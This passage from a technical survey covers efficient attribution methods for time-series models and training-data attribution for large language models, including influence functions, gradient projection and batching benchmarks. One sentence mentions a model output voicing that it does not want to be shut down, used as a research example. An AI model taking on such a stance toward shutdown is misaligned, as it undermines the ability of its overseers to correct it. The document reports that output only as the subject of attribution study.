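The oldest reading contributes −0.2 by leaving. Readings 3 and 4 contribute −0.3 because the model gives them less weight as they age, although their values haven't changed. Kim and colleagues prove that this breakdown adds up to the change in the prediction if the method also satisfies completeness.

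Subtracting by position instead gives −0.1, 0 and −0.4, but each of these numbers compares two different readings. The −0.4, for example, compares reading 5 with reading 4. The numbers still add up to −0.5, so checking the total won't reveal the mistake.

#### From 45,872 explanations to 1,000

Kim and colleagues compare only windows that overlap, since more distant ones share no readings. With 1,000 windows of length 48, the gap can be anything from 1 to 47 steps, and the number of pairs is

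(1,000 − 1) + (1,000 − 2) + … + (1,000 − 47) = 45,872

With the subtraction rule, 1,000 stored maps cover all the pairs. If integrated gradients uses 50 points, computing these maps takes 50,000 forward-and-backward passes. Explaining each pair through g takes about 4.6 million passes, because every point involves two windows. At four bytes per number, the maps take up about 6 MB.

Reuse saves much less if nobody needs all the pairs. Using g to explain only the 999 changes between adjacent steps takes 99,900 passes, so reuse halves the work.

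Subtraction fails for nonlinear methods. Dynamask learns a mask over the readings by optimisation, with penalties that favour sparse and smooth masks, and the difference between two such masks does not necessarily explain the difference between the predictions. Kim and colleagues tested this with cumulative prediction difference, the sum of the absolute changes in g as the 50 highest-scoring readings are removed one at a time. Higher values are better. Subtracting Dynamask's maps scored 0.14, while applying Dynamask to g scored 11.72. The subtracted scores also had a correlation of −0.19 with the measured effects of removal.

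### SWING's four paths

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros passes through inputs that no patient would produce. Kim and colleagues' own method, Shifted Window Integrated Gradients (SWING), instead uses two baselines from the patient's recent past, the windows that end one step before T₁ and one step before T₂. It connects each baseline to both of the windows being compared, which makes four paths.

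Each path connects the actual windows in between with straight lines. SWING adds the scores along the two paths that end at T₂, subtracts the scores along the two that end at T₁, and halves the result. The two baseline predictions cancel, so the scores add up to the change in the prediction, apart from the error from using a finite number of points.

The table compares SWING with integrated gradients and the best of the other 13 methods that Kim and colleagues tested, all on a recurrent network. Cumulative prediction preservation measures how much the prediction changes when the 50 lowest-scoring readings are removed, so lower values are better.

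| Data and measure | Integrated gradients | Best other method | SWING |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, difference (higher is better) | 13.42 | 19.64 | 23.87 |
| MIMIC-III, preservation (lower is better) | 33.55 | 29.22 | 17.76 |
| PhysioNet 2019, difference | 2.68 | 2.73 | 3.10 |
| PhysioNet 2019, preservation | 3.19 | 3.06 | 2.27 |
| MIMIC-III, 24 steps apart, difference | 45.75 | 58.83 | 41.07 |
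| MIMIC-III, 24 steps apart, preservation | 103.48 | 97.93 | 60.29 |

MIMIC-III is the hospital task described earlier, and PhysioNet 2019 is a sepsis prediction task. SWING did best on both measures for adjacent steps. When the steps were 24 apart, it was still much better at identifying unimportant readings, but worse than integrated gradients at finding those with the largest effects.

Kim and colleagues' test may favour SWING, because the test replaces each removed reading with the previous one, and SWING also compares each reading with the previous one between adjacent windows. They had a good reason to choose this replacement, since using zeros produced much less realistic inputs. But a method with a zero baseline measures the effect of replacing readings with zeros.

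SWING took 0.35 seconds per example and integrated gradients took 0.08 seconds, and both used a peak of 448 MB of memory. The main text describes SWING as having no additional computational overhead, but an appendix states that it does. The code repository, AITRICS's *Delta-XAI*, lists TITAN RTX graphics processors as the hardware.

### Reusing the paths between steps

SWING's baselines move with the data, so the rule for fixed baselines doesn't apply. But its paths overlap, which allows a different kind of reuse. The savings below are derived from the published formulas, not measured.

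Write Lₛ for the scores along the straight line from the window ending at step s − 1 to the window ending at step s. When T₁ = t − 1 and T₂ = t, the four paths are:

| Path | Last steps of its windows | Scores | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline to T₂ | t − 2, t − 1, t | Lₜ₋₁ + Lₜ | + |
| Second baseline to T₂ | t − 1, t | Lₜ | + |
| First baseline to T₁ | t − 2, t − 1 | Lₜ₋₁ | − |
| Second baseline to T₁ | t − 1 | 0 | − |

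The last path has zero length because the second baseline is the same window as the one at T₁. The first path joins the second and third end to end. At the next step, the line that now forms the second path becomes the third. Each step therefore adds only one new line, Lₜ, and the software can keep Lₜ₋₁ from the previous step.

The two copies of Lₜ₋₁ don't cancel, because SWING assigns one to the readings in the new window and subtracts the other from the readings in the old window. The result is

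SWING = [Lₜ at t] + ½ × ([Lₜ₋₁ at t] − [Lₜ₋₁ at t − 1])

where "at t" means that the scores go to the readings in the window ending at step t. The second part moves credit between neighbouring readings without changing the total.

In the three-reading example, L₄ is (0.1, −0.2, 0) and L₅ is (−0.1, 0, −0.4). SWING gives readings 2 to 5 scores of −0.05, 0.05, −0.10 and −0.40, which add up to −0.5. Reading 5 gets most of the credit. It scored 0 with the zero baseline because its value is also zero.

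Kim and colleagues' algorithm computes 51 gradients on each path, or 204 per step. With reuse, a new line needs 50, because it starts where the previous line ended. That is about a quarter of the 204. The joined path would have 100 intervals instead of 50, so the scores would differ slightly from the published algorithm's.

The same lines can be used for longer gaps, because every SWING path is a chain of these lines and going backward along a line reverses the sign of its scores. If the software stores a running total of Lₛ by window position, it can subtract two totals to get the scores for any path, then align them. All 45,872 pairs would then need about 50,000 gradients, compared with 9.4 million if each pair were computed separately. As before, the class must stay the same.

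A simpler option is to use fewer points. Kim and colleagues found that SWING's results stayed stable with 10 to 100 points per path. Using 10 points would reduce the 204 gradients to 44 without any reuse.

### Explaining only some steps

*AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure et al., 2026) saves computation by skipping most explanations. The system monitors sensors in a datacenter, where a detector computes an anomaly score from the last 20 observations every 10 seconds. An engineer who receives an alert needs to know which sensors changed the score.

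Each new SWING map takes 260 gradient evaluations, from four paths with 65 points each. The system computes a new map when the anomaly score departs from its running average by more than 2.5 or 3 times the usual amount (depending on the sensors), when the sensor readings start changing at an unusual rate, or when the current map is 60 steps old.

Rajkumar and colleagues measured the separate effects of batching and skipping on 101 consecutive decisions. The table shows the average time per decision on a T4 graphics processor.

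| | New map at every step | New map at 17 of 101 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients one at a time | 2,626 ms | 444 ms |
| Gradients in batches | 62.59 ms | 9.75 ms |

Batching made each map about 42 times faster to compute, but still required all 260 gradients. Skipping cut the average number of gradients per decision from 260 to 44, which made the average decision another 6.4 times faster. These speedups exclude the time the detector takes to make its own predictions.

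The saving was larger on longer stretches of data. Over the full 48-hour synthetic stream, the system computed new maps at 8.1% of steps for temperature sensors and 4.6% for power sensors. In a test with 3,437 decisions, the average time fell from 66 to 5.4 milliseconds.

Even without skipping, the batched version uses less than 1% of each 10-second interval, so skipping is unnecessary for a single stream. It matters more when one processor handles many streams. By these figures, a processor could explain about 160 streams with a new map at every step, or about 1,000 with skipping at the rate in the table.

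Adding sensors need not add much time, since one backward pass covers every input. Computing a new map took about 68 milliseconds whether there were 8 sensors or 64, or any number tested in between. The extra sensors were noisy copies of the original eight, but the model still had to process each copy as a separate input.

#### Which events get a new map

Skipping is only useful if the system computes new maps when something goes wrong. On the synthetic data, 12 of 13 fault periods in each stream contained at least one new map. In those periods, the first new map came an average of 34 seconds after the fault began for temperature and 9 seconds for power.

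Rajkumar and colleagues also tested a simpler version, triggered only by the score and the age of the map, on public server data. They compared it with schedules that computed the same number of new maps, at about 6% of steps. The schedule in the last column uses the whole recording to find the largest score changes, which a live system couldn't do.

| Data | Events | Adaptive | Evenly spaced | Random | Largest score changes |
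|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three machines from SMD | 30 | 30 | 25 | 26 | 30 |
| PSM | 72 | 54 | 38 | 29 | 59 |

The adaptive schedule did better than uniform or random spacing with the same amount of computation. But an event counts as covered if it contains any new map, even one that highlights the wrong sensors.

Between updates, the system shows the most recent map, which can be up to 60 steps (10 minutes) old. For temperature, it multiplies the scores by 0.97 for each step of age, so they shrink to 16% after 60 steps. The software labels these maps "cached event context" because they explain an earlier change and their scores don't add up to the current one. If a second sensor starts to fail without moving the overall score much, the old map may stay on display. Rajkumar and colleagues have not tested whether engineers understand the fading or the label.

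Reusing paths might avoid much of this problem. A new map at every step would take 64 new gradients, if baselines were one step back, as in the original SWING, and each line had 64 intervals. The 101-decision test used an average of 44, but 84 of its maps were old. In a separate timing test, full SWING took 59 milliseconds, compared with 12 for integrated gradients between adjacent windows, which follows a single line.

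Rajkumar and colleagues' own version of SWING would save less this way because it places its baselines five steps before each window, so none of its paths has zero length. One path still recurs at the next step, but each step needs three new paths, or about 195 gradients instead of 260.

#### No advantage for SWING

Rajkumar and colleagues also tested how well the maps explain changes in the score. For 50 temperature anomalies, they replaced the highest-scoring readings with the training average in both windows, increasing the number replaced from one to eight, and measured how much the difference between the two anomaly scores shrank. A larger reduction is better.

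| Method | Average reduction |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.026 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.024 |
| LIME | 0.011 |
| Integrated gradients between adjacent windows | 0.006 |
| SWING | −0.015 |

SWING had the lowest average, and masking its top readings slightly increased the difference in scores. It trailed KernelSHAP, LIME and zero-baseline integrated gradients by more than the estimated sampling error, but Rajkumar and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The test used one trained model, and none of the five methods had a result clearly above zero.

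The result doesn't directly contradict Kim and colleagues, because the tests differ in several ways. Rajkumar and colleagues replace readings with an average, which suits zero-baseline methods on normalised data, while Kim and colleagues carry the previous reading forward. The five-step lag may also hurt SWING. When Kim and colleagues moved its baselines from one step back to five, with predictions 24 steps apart, its preservation score worsened from 60 to 72.

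In this test, the zero-baseline method subtracts two aligned single-step maps, as the reuse rule allows. It did at least as well as SWING, and its maps can be reused for further pairs without computing new gradients.

### Shapley values for long sequences

Shapley values are harder to compute for streams because every additional time step doubles the number of possible sets of sources. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of sources by merging old events into one. It explains a recurrent network used to detect stolen bank accounts from a customer's history of logins, transactions and changes to account settings. The test histories averaged 182 events.

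The method splits the history into an older and a more recent part and treats each as a single source. The older part's Shapley value is then

½ × {[F(old) − F(none)] + [F(all) − F(recent)]}

where F is the model's output when only the named part is present, with average values in place of the rest. The search starts with nearly all events in the older part and moves the boundary back one event at a time. It stops when the older part's value falls below a threshold, and those events then share one score. F(all) and F(none) are the same for every split, so each new split needs only two further runs.

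With a threshold of 0.025, merging reduced the average number of sources from 182 to 33 and the median from 138.5 to 14. Bento and colleagues allowed 32,000 runs per explanation, which is enough to calculate exact Shapley values for about 15 sources. Merging raised the share of histories short enough for exact calculation from 10% to 58%. It also made the scores more consistent, lowering their relative standard deviation across repeated runs from 1.71 to 0.98.

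Merging doesn't shorten every history. The longest one still had 1,130 sources. Merging can also hide events that matter, because large positive and negative effects in the older part can cancel and give it a small total.

If the model is a recurrent network, each run could also skip the older, merged events by starting from a stored state. Only two states need storing, because the merged events are either all present or all absent. For a history of average length, each run would then process about 32 events instead of 182. TimeSHAP doesn't do this because it is designed for models that it can access only through their inputs and outputs.

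*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to models that predict at every step, explaining each prediction from all the steps up to that point. Exact Shapley values are linear in the output being explained, so subtracting one step's explanation from another's would also explain the change in prediction between them, as long as the baseline stays fixed. Merging events into a group complicates this subtraction, because an event may have its own score at one step and belong to the merged group at the next.

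*DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values directly to the change between consecutive predictions in patient monitoring. Some earlier methods use a generative model to fill in removed values, which takes a lot of computation. DeltaSHAP considers only combinations of the variables that were observed. On the MIMIC-III task, the paper reports 33% less computing time and 62% better explanation quality than earlier methods.

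## Scoring many training examples against many outputs

Training data attribution scores the examples a model learned from instead of the parts of its input. It can help developers trace unwanted behaviour to its origin, find mislabelled data or choose what to train on. Measuring a leave-one-out score directly is far harder here, because it requires retraining the model without the example. Gradient methods compare two gradients instead of retraining the model, and they can reuse each gradient in many comparisons.

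### A score from two gradients

Call the output to be explained a query, for example a prompt and its response. Let g_q be the gradient of the loss (the negative log-probability) on the query, and g_z the gradient of the loss on training example z. Both are gradients with respect to the model's parameters, not its input. One small training step on z changes the parameters by −η g_z, where η is the learning rate, so the query's loss changes by about −η (g_q · g_z). This gives the simplest score:

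score(z, q) = g_q · g_z

If g_q = (1, 1) and g_z = (3, 0), the score is 3, and a step with η = 0.01 lowers the query's loss by about 0.03. A positive score means that training on the example makes the query's response more likely.

Each score is the inner product of a training sequence's gradient and a query's gradient, so 512 training sequences and four queries give 512 × 4 = 2,048 scores from only 512 + 4 = 516 gradients. A fifth query would add 512 scores but require only one more gradient. Because the inner product is linear in the query's gradient, one gradient, that of the summed log-probability, is enough to score a whole response. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients, so it is not linear in the query's gradient.

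The main difficulty is the size of the gradients. Each gradient has one entry per parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient takes up 16 GB at two bytes per entry, and 512 gradients take up about 8 TB.

### Correcting for curvature

The plain inner product treats all directions in parameter space alike, although the rest of the training data may hold the parameters firmly in place in some directions and loosely in others. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, correct for this. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using the score

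score(z, q) = g_qᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ g_z

Here G measures the curvature of the training loss in each direction, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse stable. Suppose G + λI has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Training examples with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2) have plain scores of 3 and 2. After the correction, the scores are 0.3 and 2, so the second example now ranks higher.

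The correction is needed only once per query. Software can first compute v_q = (G + λI)⁻¹ g_q and then take its inner product with every training gradient, so the example needs four corrections instead of 512. This order matters because older methods found each corrected gradient with an iterative algorithm that could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient calculation.

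The curvature matrix G is too large to store. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its part of G has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. The K-FAC approximation replaces that part with two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and inverts each only once per model. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, a refinement that fits the curvature along each direction more accurately. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and much faster.

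Even with better curvature estimates, the scores don't reliably predict the effects of retraining. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions often predict these effects poorly for neural networks. They tested EK-FAC against a more local change, in which the model learns from the new example while penalties keep its parameters and outputs close to the original ones.

### Comparing gradients without forming them

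Most of a transformer's parameters are in linear layers, whose gradients have a useful structure. At position t, a layer with weight matrix W receives an activation vector aₜ and outputs Waₜ. Let dₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for the weights is then a sum over positions:

∂loss/∂W = Σₜ dₜaₜᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th entry of dₜ times the c-th entry of aₜ. To compare two such matrices, daᵀ and d′a′ᵀ, multiply matching entries and add the results. The sum splits into two factors:

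Σ over r and c of (d_r a_c)(d′_r a′_c) = (d · d′)(a · a′)

For two whole sequences, the inner product of their weight gradients is therefore

Σₜ Σₛ (aₜ · a′ₛ)(dₜ · d′ₛ)

where t runs over the positions in one sequence and s over those in the other. Nothing in this formula requires either gradient matrix.

For example, suppose a training sequence has two positions, with a₁ = (1, 2), d₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and d₂ = (2, 1), and a query has one position, with a′ = (3, 1) and d′ = (1, 2). The first training position contributes 5 × 1 = 5 and the second contributes 1 × 4 = 4, for a total of 9. Computing the full gradients first gives the same total. The training gradient has rows (1, 4) and (0, 1), the query gradient has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and their inner product is 3 + 4 + 0 + 2 = 9.

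One backward call also supplies separate activations and output gradients for every sequence in a batch, whereas the usual weight gradients are summed across sequences. The software can skip computing the weight gradients. In *dattri-LLM*, which describes a library for training data attribution, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that computing them anyway made attribution 7% to 19% slower.

#### When the shortcut stops paying

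For a layer with Nᵢ inputs and Nₒ outputs, the activations and output gradients of a sequence of T tokens take T(Nᵢ + Nₒ) numbers, while the weight gradient takes NᵢNₒ. Storing the vectors takes less space when

T < NᵢNₒ / (Nᵢ + Nₒ)

This limit is 2,048 tokens for a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs. The limit for arithmetic also depends on the number of comparisons. The shortcut compares every position in one sequence with every position in the other, so its work for each pair of sequences grows with T². Forming a matrix takes work proportional to T, but this happens only once per sequence, and the work for each later comparison doesn't depend on length. With more queries, forming the matrices therefore becomes worthwhile at shorter sequence lengths. The table applies the leading terms of dattri-LLM's operation counts to the same layer and 512 training sequences, assuming all sequences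 are the same length.

| Queries | Length at which the two routes take equal work |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,050 tokens |
| 4 | about 520 tokens |
| 16 | about 150 tokens |

dattri-LLM estimates both amounts of work for each layer and uses the smaller, which doesn't change the scores apart from rounding. In a test with one query on Pythia-410M, always forming the matrices took 16% to 50% longer than this automatic choice on sequences of 32 to 512 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, always using the shortcut took about 17% longer. The automatic choice was never more than about 3% slower than the better fixed one.

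#### Scores within a training sequence

The same vectors also give each position's contribution to a training sequence's score. If R is the query's gradient matrix for a layer, with or without the curvature correction, position t contributes dₜᵀRaₜ, and the contributions add up to the sequence's score. Grosse and colleagues warn that a position's contribution isn't the effect of deleting its token, because aₜ contains information from earlier tokens and dₜ depends on later ones. Contributions also appear one position early, so if learning to predict "George" matters, the score is assigned to the word before it.

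### Random projection

When sequences are long or the training set is large, the gradients need to be compressed. Random projection does this by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix P with k rows, where k is much smaller than the number of parameters. If P's entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/k, then for any two gradients g and g′, the average of (Pg) · (Pg′) over random choices of P is g · g′. The typical error is proportional to 1/√k. Every gradient must be multiplied by the same P, or the comparison is meaningless.

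For a large model, even P is a problem. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, calculate that projecting the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would take a 128 TB matrix. Their method, LoGRA, reduces this to about 1 GB by projecting the two sets of vectors separately:

Σₜ (Pₒdₜ)(Pᵢaₜ)ᵀ = Pₒ (Σₜ dₜaₜᵀ) Pᵢᵀ

The right-hand side projects the full gradient, and the left-hand side computes the same result without forming that gradient. If each vector shrinks to 64 entries, a layer's gradient becomes a 64-by-64 matrix of 4,096 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The position-by-position shortcut then saves storage only below 32 tokens, rather than 2,048, so it is usually better to form the small matrix directly.

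If the projected training gradients are saved on disk, a new query can be scored by computing its gradient and comparing it with the stored ones, without running the model on the training data again. Choe and colleagues report up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC and a fivefold reduction in GPU memory on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of data. Much of the speedup probably comes from storing the training gradients, which EK-FAC normally recomputes for each batch of queries. Computing and storing them still takes about as much computation as one training pass over the data.

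### Low-rank storage

Once the gradients are on disk, reading them becomes the bottleneck. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed LoGRA on a small GPT-2 model with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries. Loading the gradients took 96% of the total 211 seconds.

LoRIF stores a rank-1 approximation of each projected gradient matrix, the outer product of two vectors. A 32-by-32 matrix then takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. In the GPT-2 test, rank-1 storage cut the query time from 211 seconds to 11, and a low-rank approximation of the curvature matrix cut it further to 7. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces a loss of safety in language models back to their training data, also stores its gradients as rank-1 approximations.

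On OLMo-3-7B, a rank-1 approximation kept only 31% to 39% of the gradients' squared size, depending on the type of layer. But it takes so little space that LoRIF can start from a much larger projection, which more than made up for the loss. The table shows results for 2.2 million training examples and a batch of 1,000 queries. The tail-patch score is the rise in the probability of a query's response after one training step on its highest-scoring examples.

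| Method | Storage | Query time | Tail-patch score | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.55% | 68 hours |
| LoRIF, same projection | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.50% | 68 hours |
| LoRIF, projection 64 times larger | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.99% | 72 hours |

Both methods have to compute the gradients, which takes nearly all the preparation time. For Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million training examples, preparation took 180 to 200 hours on two GPUs. On OLMo, the larger LoRIF projection takes four extra hours to prepare, and its faster searches make up for that time after about 46 batches of 1,000 queries.

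### Keeping the queries in memory

If all the queries are known beforehand, the software doesn't need to store the training gradients. It can hold the queries' corrected gradients in memory, compute each training gradient once, compare it with every query and discard it. Grosse and colleagues call this query batching. Without it, each query would need its own pass over the training data, and one pass over the full dataset would take as much computation as pretraining.

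Memory limits how many query gradients can be held at once, so Grosse and colleagues compress them and leave the training gradients uncompressed. They store each layer's corrected query gradient as a rank-32 approximation, which takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million for a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs. Hundreds of queries then fit in memory, and the compression had a negligible effect on the scores for the 52-billion-parameter model.

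*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used the same design to score 5 million documents in one pass for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The paper checked compressed query gradients and a coarser curvature matrix together on a smaller problem, with 4,656 documents and 32 queries. The resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.95 or 0.93 with the original method's scores, depending on how coarse the matrix was.

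Grosse and colleagues also tried computing gradients only for the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This reduces the computation for a single query, but it can exclude sequences that are related in meaning but use different words, which were often the interesting ones for the largest model. For that model's output about not wanting to be shut down, one of the most influential sequences was a story about a man struggling to survive in the desert.

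*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that supports both approaches. It can store training gradients for later queries, or stream the training data past a fixed set of queries and keep only the scores. Streaming needs little disk space and no lossy compression, but new queries require another pass over the data.

Quirke and colleagues also compared four methods by retraining GPT-2 400 times and measuring how well summed scores predicted the results. EK-FAC without compression had an average rank correlation of 0.26, and TrackStar, which projects its gradients, had 0.18. MAGIC reached 0.98 by differentiating through the entire training run instead of using gradients from the finished model. However, each MAGIC query needs its own backward pass through training, so it can't save computation by reusing the same training gradients for every query.

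### Averaging over denoising steps

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The training loss for an image is an average over noise levels, or time steps, so its gradient is also an average. Attribution methods usually estimate this gradient from K time steps.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, average the K gradients before projecting them. Because projection is linear, the result is exact:

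P × (g₁ + … + g_K)/K = (Pg₁ + … + Pg_K)/K

For example, suppose the gradients at two time steps are (2, 4) and (4, 0), and the projection adds the two entries. Projecting first gives 6 and 4, with an average of 5. Averaging first gives (3, 2), which also projects to 5. The order would matter if the method scaled each gradient to length 1 before averaging.

Each image still needs K gradients, but only one projection instead of K. For 5,000 training images and 100 time steps, this reduces the number of projections from 500,000 to 5,000 but leaves 500,000 gradients to compute. Adding the losses before differentiating wouldn't remove that work, because each time step uses a different noisy copy of the image and so needs its own forward and backward pass.

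Using fewer time steps reduces the number of gradients but makes the scores less accurate. Zheng and colleagues measured this on images generated by a model trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They retrained the model on random halves of the data, and the table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual results. TRAK, an earlier method, uses the gradient of the training loss. Their own method, D-TRAK, uses the gradient of the squared size of the noise the model predicts.

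| Time steps | TRAK | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

D-TRAK did slightly better with 10 time steps than TRAK did with 1,000, so changing the function saved far more computation than averaging before projection. Zheng and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this. The correlations are low even with all 1,000 steps.

### Speed and memory in dattri-LLM

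The dattri-LLM benchmark uses Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters and 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each. It uses one query for models up to 32 billion parameters and four for the two largest, where 516 gradients give the 2,048 scores described earlier. The benchmark compares dattri-LLM with Bergson, LogIX (the software that Choe and colleagues released with LoGRA) and Kronfluence, a library for K-FAC and EK-FAC. Each library ran on four H200 GPUs with the largest batch that fitted. The table shows training sequences per second, and a dash means the library ran out of memory.

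| Method and model size | dattri-LLM | Bergson | Kronfluence | LogIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inner product, 3 billion | 186 | 43 | 64 | 35 |
| Plain inner product, 110 billion | 6.9 | 4.9 | – | – |
| EK-FAC, 3 billion | 116 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 26 |
| EK-FAC, 32 billion | 16.1 | – | – | 6.9 |
| EK-FAC, 110 billion | 5.6 | – | – | – |

dattri-LLM computed all 2,048 plain scores for a 110-billion-parameter model in about 74 seconds. Across the benchmark, it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

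The hundredfold gaps for EK-FAC are not a fair measure of the software's efficiency, because dattri-LLM and LogIX projected the vectors to 64 entries, while Kronfluence has no such option and Bergson used full-size curvature matrices. The comparison with LogIX is closer. With the same projection and batch size, dattri-LLM was on average 3.8 times as fast as LogIX on the two curvature methods.

Compression explains much of the difference in memory too. With EK-FAC on the 3-billion-parameter model and a batch size of 1, dattri-LLM used 12.9 GB, Kronfluence 73.7 GB and Bergson 90.8 GB. LogIX used even less, 8.2 GB, but it can't split a model across GPUs, so it couldn't run the two largest models.

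Liu and colleagues also ran dattri-LLM and its competitors with equal batch sizes on Pythia-410M, using 1,024 training sequences and one A40 GPU. For plain inner products with projection, dattri-LLM and Bergson took similar times, 41 and 39 seconds, because running the model took up most of the time. With projected EK-FAC, dattri-LLM took 58 seconds to produce 1,024 scores for one query and 59 seconds to produce 16,384 scores for 16 queries.

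The effect of projection on accuracy varied between models. In a separate test, dattri-LLM removed single sequences from short training runs and compared the scores with the measured changes in loss on 64 queries. On GPT-2, projection raised EK-FAC's rank correlation from 0.66 to 0.70. On OLMo-3-7B, it cut the time from 3,444 seconds to 126 but lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.30. A method that follows each example's effect through later training updates reached 0.63 on OLMo in 170 seconds, using a random subset of gradient entries. This method needs gradients and optimiser states recorded during training, so it can't be used when only the final parameters are available.

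## When batching does not save time

Batching doesn't help when a method needs the result of one run before it can set up the next. Training-data attribution and leave-one-out avoid this problem because the first can compute its gradients, and the second can run its altered prompts, in any order. But even independent runs gain little from sharing a call if a single run already keeps the hardware busy.

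### A test for batchability

Three questions determine whether a method's runs can share a call:

1. Can the software write out all the inputs before the first run?
2. Does the model return a separate result for each sequence, whatever else is in the batch?
3. Does any run need the result of an earlier one?

The second question concerns the model and its software, not the attribution method. A function that returns the average loss over a batch fails this test, and so does a model with batch normalisation in training mode. Even a model that passes can give slightly different numbers for the same input in different batches. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* that rounding depends on which requests the hardware processes together. As a result, a generated answer can change length even if the model always picks the most likely token.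 A method that generates new answers should therefore run the unaltered prompt in several batches to measure how much the answer varies when nothing has been removed.

The other two questions separate the methods more clearly, including several that work quite differently from those covered so far. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) builds up a small set of tokens that is enough to produce the model's prediction. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces random sets of tokens until the scores pass a stopping test. Dynamask (Crabbé and van der Schaar, *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, 2021) and Extrmask (Enguehard, *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, 2023) learn a mask that hides unimportant readings in a time series. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a second network to output Shapley values directly.

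| Method | Inputs ready before the first run? | Needs earlier results? | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (leave-one-out) | Yes | No | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | No | 1 |
| Shapley sampling, fixed number of orders | Yes | No | 1 |
| Hierarchical search | First level only | Yes | 1 per level |
| Greedy rationales | First step only | Yes | 1 per chosen token |
| ReAGent | Yes, except for the stopping tests | Only to decide when to stop | 2 per block of steps |
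| Dynamask | No | Yes | 1 per gradient step, typically 1,000 |
| Extrmask | No | Yes | 1 per gradient step |
| Trained explainer | Yes, once trained | Only during training | 1 |

Shapley sampling restores sources one at a time, but its prompts can all run together because each random order fixes in advance which sources are present at every stage. For example, 20 orders of 20 sentences give about 400 prompts. The method needs more rounds only if the software keeps adding orders until the estimates settle.

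### Methods with dependent rounds

If a method makes its calls in R rounds, and each round depends on the results of the one before, it takes at least R times as long as its shortest call, however much hardware is available. Hierarchical searches usually have few rounds. AttriBoT has two, and TracLLM has six in the earlier example with 200 passages.

Greedy rationalization runs one round for each token it selects. Suppose the model predicted "bark", and the set so far contains only "dogs". The algorithm tries adding each of the other words. Adding "hungry" gives "bark" a probability of 0.13, and adding "loud" gives it 0.41, so the algorithm adds "loud" to the set. The search stops when "bark" becomes the most likely next word. One model call can score all the candidates in a round, but the next round can't start until the algorithm has chosen a word.

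In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality". Finding four such tokens in a 1,000-token prompt would take four rounds and 3,994 runs. Each run processes only one to four tokens, so the total is 9,980 tokens, about the same as reading the prompt ten times. However, the method requires fine-tuning, because ordinary language models handle fragments badly. For example, given only the word "the" somewhere after the first position, GPT-2 predicted another "the".

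#### ReAGent could use larger batches

Each step of ReAGent replaces a random 30% of the tokens with substitutes from another language model, RoBERTa. If the target's probability falls, the replaced tokens' scores go up and the other tokens' scores go down. The method then replaces the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens and stops if the target is still among the model's top three predictions.

The choice of tokens doesn't depend on the scores, so the software could draw 32 random sets at once and run them in a single call. It could then use the results to compute the scores after each of the 32 steps, and run all 32 stopping tests in a second call. A search of 364 steps, the average for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, would take 24 calls instead of about 730, with at most 31 unneeded steps.

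The total computation would still be large. Zhao and Shan average the scores from three searches, which takes about 2,200 forward passes on GPT-J for one target token. Their test inputs averaged only 35 to 50 tokens, so leave-one-out would have taken about 50 passes. They found ReAGent more faithful than seven other methods in most comparisons, but they didn't compare it with leave-one-out.

#### Learned masks

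Dynamask gives each reading a mask value from 0 (hidden) to 1 (kept). At each step it blurs the input according to the current mask, runs the model forward and backward, and adjusts the mask so that the prediction stays close to the original while only a chosen share of the readings is kept. Each step starts from the previous step's mask, so the steps must run one after another. If one forward and backward pass takes 30 milliseconds, 1,000 steps take at least 30 seconds.

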